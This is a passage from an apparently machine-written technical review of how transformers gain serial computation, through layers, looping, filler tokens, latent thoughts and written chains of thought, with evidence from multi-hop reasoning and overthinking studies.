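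The number of tokens required can also be impractically large. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding a path in a directed graph uses a number of tokens quadratic in the input length, or roughly 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens. They consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice.

### Latent thought and padding

A network can also take extra steps without writing anything, by running its layers again on its internal numbers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares chain of thought with this kind of latent thought, in the form of a looped transformer. According to its review of earlier results, a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. If the usual conjectures hold, the looped transformer can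 do strictly more when the number of iterations is only logarithmic.

A looped network can need fewer steps than chain of thought because each loop updates every position at once, while each new token adds a result at only one position. To compose a thousand permutations, a looped network can combine neighbouring pairs in each round and finish after about ten rounds, but the obvious chain of thought takes a thousand tokens.

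The looped network can still do more arithmetic. If one round takes about as much computation per position as one ordinary pass, ten rounds over 1,000 positions take about 10,000 units of work. A chain of thought that reads 1,000 input tokens and writes 1,000 more takes about 2,000 units. In this example, looping uses fewer serial steps but five times as much total computation.

Chain of thought also has an advantage, because a model usually picks its tokens at random according to the probabilities it computes. The same paper argues that this randomness lets the model approximate answers to some problems that are too hard to solve exactly. The looped transformer in the comparison is deterministic, so it can't use randomness this way.

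Pause tokens let a model do more parallel work, but they add no serial depth. Their content does not depend on anything the model has computed, so the software could feed them all in at once, and the longest chain of steps is still one pass through the layers.

In another 2025 paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0, the upper limit for fixed depth. Looping the padded network log n times raises its power to TC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with majority gates whose depth grows with log n. More loops raise it further.

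### The serial scaling hypothesis

Machine learning has advanced largely by doing more work in parallel. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Yuxi Liu and colleagues draw on this line of theory to argue that some problems are inherently serial, and that progress on them will require more sequential steps, however much parallel hardware is available. Their examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making.

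The hypothesis is plausible for the hardest version of each task, but it's unclear how much of the everyday version it covers. Simulating an arbitrary physical system may require every intermediate step, while a formula gives the position of a planet on a simple orbit at any date. A task can also look completely serial when it isn't, as in the permutation example, where pairing allows the work to be done in parallel.

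Most surprisingly, Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network inside cannot solve inherently serial problems, even though each denoising step starts from the result of the last. They argue that if the network has learned the correct denoising rule, the model approaches a definite limit as the steps become finer, and a bounded number of steps already comes close to that limit. Further steps improve the approximation but don't let the model solve a harder class of problem.

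The proof assumes that the network has learned that rule. A network that departed from it and used its half-finished output to store the intermediate results of a calculation might gain serial depth from its steps. But when a diffusion model works as intended, extra steps beyond some point don't extend the chain of reasoning, which undercuts the "yes" that Gladstone and colleagues give diffusion for dynamic allocation.

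## What trained models can do in a single pass

The theorems about fixed depth leave open whether a real model with 80 or 100 layers fails at anything a user would ask. Researchers test this by making a model answer immediately, without written reasoning, so that all the computation has to fit within the layers of one forward pass.

### Two facts in one pass

The standard test is a two-hop question, where the answer to one question is needed to ask the next. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain that the order of the layers matters because transformers seem to store each fact in a few neighbouring layers, and within a pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If "John Lennon" emerges at layer 20 but the fact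 about his wife is stored in layer 10, the model can no longer look her up in that pass. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy at about 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once.

In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two hops inside the network, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the model internally recalled Stevie Wonder more strongly when the prompt mentioned him indirectly than when it mentioned someone else, and whether the model then used its stored information about his mother. They took the two together as a sign of two-hop reasoning.

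A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model may have read "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" in the same documents and learned to associate them directly. Balesni and colleagues tested leading models on real-world questions that Biran and colleagues had compiled in 2024. The models did worse without written reasoning than with it, although the gap may shrink in larger models. Balesni and colleagues controlled for some shortcuts but could not rule out that the models had memorised the answers.

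*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models scored 80% when the intermediate answer was a country but only 5% when it was a year, as in asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of hops relative to the number of layers cannot explain the difference.

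Balesni and colleagues removed the shortcuts by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing." For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

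The researchers then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, so that the facts were in the right order. Separately, they trained layer 10 to represent the link between the two facts, such as Hay. Neither experiment got the model to combine two invented facts.

But models could combine invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The depth was the same in all of these cases, so the network had enough layers for two hops, but the way it had learned the facts varied. One possible explanation is that the original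 training, which presents a fact in many contexts, stores it in more layers or in a form that later layers can use more easily.

### Longer chains in more recent models

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models released up to late 2025 on chains of real but unrelated facts. One two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Answering one of the three-hop questions requires Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37), the US state that was 37th to join the union (Nebraska), and then that state's flower (goldenrod). Greenblatt avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

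| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt also contained meaningless filler tokens, which add no serial depth. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores.

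Lack of knowledge does not explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did worse than Opus 4 on this test, answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The newest models tested are about a year old, and performance has risen a lot since GPT-4, so current models can probably do more.

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, which is worse than expected from the shorter chains. If Gemini succeeds at each link between two facts 60% of the time, it should answer 36% of three-hop questions, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. The calculation is rough because the question types differ, but it suggests there may be a limit at around the fourth recall.

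Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, so that it could look up each answer in the prompt. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Its layers can therefore carry out four dependent lookups, so the number of serial steps alone doesn't set the limit. But recalling a fact from the weights may need more layers than finding it in the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that four recalls would fit in a single pass.

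Another of his experiments isolates the effect of a single extra step. In 2023, Leo Gao had predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two questions as a test. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall the two facts in parallel and then add them (92 + 76 = 168), and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, or lead). This question requires one more recall after the addition. Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini succeeded in 80% of attempts with filler tokens.

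The same pattern appeared in larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% when it had to convert the sum into an element's name. Gemini dropped from 89% to 36%. Models recall the periodic table very well, so they probably fail because the sum becomes available too late in the pass for the layers that store the names to use it.

Models can also solve some competition mathematics problems in a single pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier post by Greenblatt, Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right answer to 45% of a set of fairly easy ones. We can't infer from this score how many serial steps the model performed, because it may have found a more parallel route.

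### How trained models use their layers

A model that fails at four hops might have too few layers, or it might have enough and use them badly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total at every position in the text. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much later layers' contributions changed.

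Skipping a layer in the first half of the network disturbed much of the computation that followed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it and, apart from a few layers near the top, almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second half still mattered for the current prediction. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions moved rapidly towards the final one. The upper layers seem mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than compute results that further steps can use.

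Csordás and colleagues also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in a question. However, they used only 20 examples per level, and the next symbol in a worked solution to a hard problem may be as easy to predict as in a simple sum. The second objection is weaker for the multi-hop questions, where more hops should require more work before the answer.

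Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in the Qwen 2.5 family. One of their measures locates the layer where the network switches from erasing information in the running total to strengthening what is already there. In the 64-layer model, this was layer 43 for everyday sentence completion and layer 46 for both primary-school and competition mathematics. In a version trained to write long chains of thought, it was layer 42, 42 and 46 for the same three tasks. Reasoning training therefore seems to have improved the model by making it write more, without increasing the effective depth of each pass.

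Estimates of how much depth goes unused are less certain than the finding that depth does not follow difficulty. Another of their measures, based on the logit lens, puts the transition in the 64-layer models at layers 55 to 60, which leaves few layers idle. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures are unstable. In one small model, the logit lens put the transition at layer 1.

Deeper models do tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues used a small Qwen model's internal numbers to predict a larger one's, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (ICML 2026) proposes a different mechanism. It reports that prediction error falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar jobs and their errors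 average out. In both accounts, more layers make a prediction more precise without giving the model longer chains of reasoning.

### Too few layers, or layers that go unused

Training small models from scratch helps separate the two explanations, because researchers can vary depth and data independently. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained networks modelled on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to answer questions of two, three and four hops. The networks learned to answer in a single pass, but each additional hop required a constant number of extra layers and multiplied the training data needed. Pairing neighbouring steps, which shortens a list of permutations, helps little here, because a model would need the birthplace of everybody's spouse before it had identified the person in the question.

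Depth is therefore a limit, but as the number of hops increases, the required training data grows much faster than the required depth. GPT-2-style networks can learn four hops, so the failures of far larger models at four hops probably come more from training than from a shortage of layers. The comparison isn't exact, because a large model has to store far more facts and cannot arrange them all to suit every possible combination.

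The training objective also affects how a network uses its layers. A language model normally learns to predict every token, including the unpredictable wording of questions. Csordás and colleagues trained some small models to predict both the questions and answers of mathematics problems, and others to predict only the answers. The answer-only models used more of their layers when working on the answer. Answer-only training also raised scores on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for a model that reuses the same layers. The researchers examined layer use on only four examples, but all the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly did not produce this effect, so the pattern of layer use learned in the original training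 may be hard to change.

Part of the problem is architectural. Because each layer adds to a running total that keeps growing, each new contribution is a smaller share of it, and the deepest layers drift towards doing nothing. Researchers call this the curse of depth. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, counter it with an operation between groups of layers:

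new total = normalised(h) + αe

Here h is the running total, e is the output of the first group of layers, and α is a fixed weight. Normalising shrinks the total to a standard size so that later layers can change it again, and adding e reintroduces information about the input.

They compared two networks with the same number of layers and the same computation per token, one with this operation and one without. Without the operation, the extra layers gave a constant advantage, with a standard, shallower transformer needing 1.08 times as much training computation to reach the same prediction error. With the operation, this factor rose from 1.19 to 1.34 as training computation grew from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Starting with fewer layers and adding more partway through training raised the factor to 1.55. This is the clearest evidence that standard transformers cannot use some of their depth well,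 since both networks had the same number of layers but one gained more from them.

It also helps explain why making a model deeper without adding weights can worsen its predictions. In *Extended Theory (2026)*, a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion weights predicted text worse than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion. The deeper model had to be narrower because the two had nearly the same number of weights.

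In *Computational depth is all you need*, a report from the research company Q Labs, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue that developers have neglected depth. By their count, leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Companies rarely publish such details. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's model repeats some of its layers, which would make each pass deeper than its layer count suggests.

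In their own experiments, Vegesna and Dahal kept the width of a language model fixed and added layers, with the normalising operation after every eighth layer. Predictions kept improving up to 128 layers, even with only a billion tokens of training text. But each added layer also added weights, so some of the gain may come from the extra weights rather than depth. Vegesna and Dahal project that a deeper design would reduce training computation by a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶ FLOPs. That budget is about 80,000 times that of the largest run Chen and colleagues used to check their forecasts.

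In one experiment, simulated robots learn by trial and error to reach a goal in a maze. A robot controlled by a 4-layer network falls over or throws itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walks upright, and one with 256 layers folds itself over the maze wall. Depth can evidently bring new abilities in that setting. For language models, the gains are in text prediction and general benchmarks, which don't measure how many facts a model can combine before it answers. Giving multi-hop questions to two models that differ only in the normalising operation would test that directly.

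## Computing longer by generating more tokens

A model that fails a three-hop question in one pass usually succeeds, without any added layers, when it can write down the intermediate answers. For example, to name the flower of the US state whose number in the order of statehood equals Pushkin's age at death, a model must recall 37, then Nebraska, then goldenrod. Suppose an 80-layer model computes 37 at layer 50 but stores the order of the states at layer 30. In a single pass, 37 arrives too late to look up the state. If the model writes "37", that token enters the next pass at layer 1, and every layer can use it. The model can then write "Nebraska" and recall the flower in another pass.

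### Chain of thought as a loop

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a whole answer as one long circuit made of copies of the same network, with the token from each copey feeding all the later ones. Attention also connects the copies, but only from lower layers to higher ones, so in a model with L layers, a chain of dependent steps that relied on attention alone could pass through at most L layers, however long the text. Each written token lets the chain continue from the first layer of the next copy, so a model that writes T tokens has a serial depth of up to about L × T.

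A model reaches this limit only if every token depends on the one before. In practice, many tokens in a written argument make the sentences read well but are not needed for the reasoning.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that probably have no constant-depth method, including composing permutations and iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after a division. Networks that answered immediately needed a great many layers or failed, while those that wrote out the steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

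However, a token carries little information from one step to the next. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model chooses the token, at about 40,960 bits when the list has 2,560 numbers. That is roughly 2,700 times as much as a token holds, but it measures storage, and nobody knows how much of it the model uses. The key-value cache also keeps each layer's results, although only higher layers can use them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, therefore slightly overstates the loss when it says that the model discards everything else in the hidden state when it picks a word.

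Researchers have tried sending other things back to the bottom layer:

| Method | What enters at the bottom | Longer serial chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or filler tokens | A symbol fixed in advance | No |
| Written chain of thought | The token the model chose | Yes |
| Continuous thoughts | The last hidden state | Yes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The chosen token and the last hidden state | Yes |
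| Block of latent vectors | All the vectors in the block, after each update | Yes, by one pass per update |

### Pause tokens and filler

A model that has read K tokens computes K lists of numbers in each layer before it predicts the next token. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues added M pause tokens, so that the model computes K + M lists. During the original training, they inserted pauses at random places in the text and did not train the model to predict them. When they later trained it on particular tasks, they put 10 or 50 pauses after each question and ignored the model's output until it had read the last pause.

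A model with a billion weights improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, and by 8 on a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in the later training produced smaller gains and lowered some scores, so the model evidently has to learn to use the extra positions.

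*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) introduces a task designed for this kind of parallel work. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every column. The strings 123, 456 and 531 do, because each column sums to 10. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. If a row of dots follows the list, the model can add one pair at each dot and, in the next layer, check whether a third string completes the sum. The work at each dot doesn't depend on the results at the others, so it can all be done in parallel.

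On lists of 12, a small four-layer model scored 100% with filler dots. Without them it scored 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. On a second task, counting pairs in a disguised list, the best scores were 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

Training the models to do this was difficult. Those that saw only dots during training did no better than models that answered immediately. Models learned to use the dots when half of the training examples spelled out all the pair sums instead. In eight of nine runs, it did not help to use examples in which each step depended on earlier ones, as steps mostly do in ordinary written reasoning. London and Kanade (2025) later proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that pauses let fixed-depth transformers solve additional problems.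 With pause tokens, their two-layer models learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which they apparently could not learn without the tokens.

Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens, but more recent models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 between each competition problem and its answer, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of dummy Latin text worked equally well, as did stating the problem five times. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised the model's score from 47% to 59%. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus.

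The effect varies a lot between models. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53% to 68% when Greenblatt repeated the problem but fell to 32% with filler, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear gain from either. Repetition may help partly because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question.

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems when given 12,000 tokens for written reasoning. Parallel computation seems to provide only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning, though the comparison isn't exact because a written chain is longer and also records intermediate results.

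### Continuous thoughts

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method that lets a model reason without writing a token at each step. The model uses its last hidden state as the next input, in place of the numbers that would represent a written token. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, it returns to writing text. Because a continuous thought doesn't have to correspond to a single word, it can in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

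The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They trained the model only to predict the text that followed the thoughts, with no target for the thoughts themselves.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
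| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles by Hao and colleagues in which the model must find a path through statements about how invented categories are related. Coconut scored almost 20 points higher on it than the written chain did, and Hao and colleagues attribute this to searching several paths at once. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after one thought, and it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, so the first thought had not fixed the model's choice.

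But the model scored nearly as well with no thoughts at all (bottom row of the table). The staged training therefore explains almost the whole gain on ProsQA, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of computation may not be what limits models on these puzzles. GSM8K provides better evidence that the thoughts help. With the same staged training, Coconut scored 10 points higher than a model using pause tokens, which provide extra positions but no serial chain. Coconut scored well below written reasoning but used about a third as many tokens.

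Training is the main obstacle. Without staged training that starts from written solutions, Coconut did no better than a model that answers immediately. Training is also slow because each thought depends on the one before, so an example with six thoughts takes seven passes in sequence. When a model trains on a written solution, all the tokens are known in advance, so one parallel pass can process them.

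A less drastic change keeps the written token but passes more information to the next step. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine each chosen token with the last hidden state and feed both into the next pass. They introduce this feedback only late in pretraining, so that most of the training stays parallel. Their models with a billion weights match or approach the performance of standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

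### Refining a block of thoughts together

Methods like Coconut did not scale well at first. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that one of Coconut's successors matched written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2 but trailed it by 9 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method, LOTUS, places 150 latent vectors after the question, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole network over them six times, updating every vector each time rather than producing thoughts one by one. Training pushes each block to encode one step of a written solution, so that the model's usual scoring step can recover the words from it.

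With the 3-billion-weight model, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning. Its thinking phase took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, the two methods were again about equally accurate, and LOTUS's thinking phase was almost seven times as fast.

Scores depended on both the serial and the parallel computation. With 150 vectors, models trained with two, four and six rounds scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. A model trained with six rounds but only one vector per block scored 49.7%.

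Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, apply a similar idea to programming. Their model refines 64 latent vectors in two rounds and begins its answer about 36 times sooner than a model that reasons in text. It averaged 63.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for the model that reasoned in text. However, a model trained to answer without reasoning reached 62.7%, so these benchmarks hardly test whether latent vectors can replace a chain of thought.

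Neither method can simply run longer on a harder problem. A seventh round lowered LOTUS's score slightly, to 69.3%. In a simpler version of the programming model, eight rounds did worse than two. Fan and colleagues chose six blocks because 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. A problem with 60 steps would need a different design, whereas a written chain has no built-in length.

### How models learned to write long chains

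Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting models for them, and then by training models on worked solutions. Zhu and colleagues describe the next step, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which led models to develop their own ways of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made this approach well known.

In outline, the model attempts the same problem many times, picking its tokens partly at random, and a program checks the final answers. If four of 16 attempts are right, training makes the tokens in those four more likely and those in the others less likely. Nobody has to mark the intermediate steps. If attempts that check a result or try a second method succeed more often, the model learns to do these things more, and its chains of thought grow longer even though the reward is not based on length.

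Trial and error is necessary because a token is a choice from a list. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual training calculation, which traces an error back through the network to adjust the weights, stops where the model picks a token. The calculation can pass through Coconut's thoughts because they are ordinary numbers. Despite this apparent advantage, Coconut's chains are far shorter than those produced by reinforcement learning.

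### Results by late 2026

The strongest reasoning models now do original mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a square table of numbers adds up one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. The theorem implies that no method can compute it using only polynomially many additions and multiplications in the size of the table. The two companies' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is another example. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

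These results cannot be credited to fixed-depth passes alone, because the companies have not disclosed the architectures. Fortune (2026) covered the report behind the rumours that Astra repeats some of its layers. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the repetition, and Raschka thinks the report may be based on a misunderstanding of the method.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he means the depth of a single pass, Astra has at most about twice GPT-4's serial depth per token, even if it repeats layers. Writing 10,000 tokens can multiply that depth by up to 10,000, so nearly all the serial computation available to Astra would still come from the tokens it writes.

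## Whether reasoning models spend more on harder problems

A model that can write 10,000 tokens before it answers can compute for much longer than one that answers immediately, but it may use those tokens on questions that don't need them.

A model that uses more tokens on harder problems can still waste some of them. Extra tokens are justified when they make a correct answer more likely. An easy problem needs few, and a problem far beyond the model's ability won't be solved even with many. The ideal number of tokens would therefore rise with difficulty while the model has a chance of solving the problem, and then fall.

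### How to measure difficulty

Researchers usually measure difficulty by how long people take, how often a model succeeds, or how large the problem is.

The time people take to solve a problem includes time spent reading it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and people's response times on abductive reasoning problems, which involve choosing the most likely explanation for some facts. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) A short response time can also mean that the person gave up.

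Success rates depend on what the model saw in training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that people scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. But the models tested in the paper did worse on the 2025 edition, possibly because the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data.

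Problem size can be an even more misleading measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Three pairs need only 11 moves. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and failed at the three-pair crossing.

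### Tokens and human response times

The best-known evidence that models reason longer on harder problems comes from a 2025 study by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, who gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because how long a model takes depends mostly on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, both people and models put the least effort into arithmetic and the most into ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

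*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and response times on seven tasks, including syllogisms and judgements about what caused an event. The correlation is 0.97 between the averages for the seven tasks, and 0.57 on average between individual problems within a task. The lower figure is more informative, because the higher one rests on seven points and the tasks differ in much besides difficulty, including how much there is to read. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in response times within a task.

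Later comparisons mostly found the same relationship. It held for abductive reasoning after the researchers corrected for the length of the problem, at least in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for dilemmas about which online posts to remove. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 made-up words, found no general relationship between token counts and response times, although the correlation was positive for OpenAI's o4-mini.

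Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues doubt that the correlation reflects extra computation in response to difficulty (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, 2026). They varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on six of de Varda's tasks, including a condition with no reasoning, and accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit numbers. They suggest that models learn from examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern.

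The first result shows that the model often didn't need its reasoning, which is a fair criticism of how it uses tokens, but it doesn't show that reasoning length fails to increase with difficulty. The arithmetic comparison is relevant to that question, but it used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang made 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic problems, varying the number of digits, the number of terms, the operation and whether the sum involved a carry. The harder version produced more tokens in 47 of them, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

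There is also some evidence that models do not merely copy the lengths of their examples. Hu and Wang cite an experiment on distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the written reasoning of a larger one. The average correlation with human response times dropped from 0.64 for the larger model to 0.34 for the smaller one. If imitation were enough, the two should have been about equal. Reinforcement learning seems to produce a better match than copying does.

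A correlation across problems doesn't show whether the tokens help. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore used de Varda's data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models wrote more when they failed than when they succeeded, about twice as much before adjusting for which puzzles were involved.

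Some people evidently gave up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful attempts of the same length. The models do write more on puzzles that people find hard, though the correlations on this task were only 0.16 to 0.30, and much of the extra writing does not lead to a solution.

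The contrast is less clear elsewhere. On a task about relations between objects, successful attempts were also longer than failed ones when Wang analysed each model separately, but each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same one.

### Long answers to easy problems

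Reasoning models often write far more than an easy problem needs, which researchers call overthinking. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on simple puzzles and found that the model often reached the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On such puzzles, models that answered without long reasoning did as well or better, with fewer tokens.

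Researchers have tested whether the extra text matters by suppressing some of it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a model with 1.5 billion weights less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually begin a check or a new approach, saved about 1,000 tokens per answer with very little loss of accuracy. But when Tu, Li and colleagues tested a similar method on a 7-billion-weight model in *DyCon* (2026), the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 40%. Checks and new approaches may be necessary on hard problems even if they are wasted on easy ones.

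Longer reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one, the model had to count two pieces of fruit, but the question also mentioned an irrelevant probability. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the probability in their answer. These tasks were designed to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

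The opposite problem is underthinking, in which a model stops too soon or, as Shim and colleagues describe it, produces fragmented chains of reasoning. This can happen even in a very long answer, if the model abandons each approach before finding out whether it works. A token count isn't enough to detect this, because ten abandoned arguments of 500 tokens each have the same total as one argument of 5,000.

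### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

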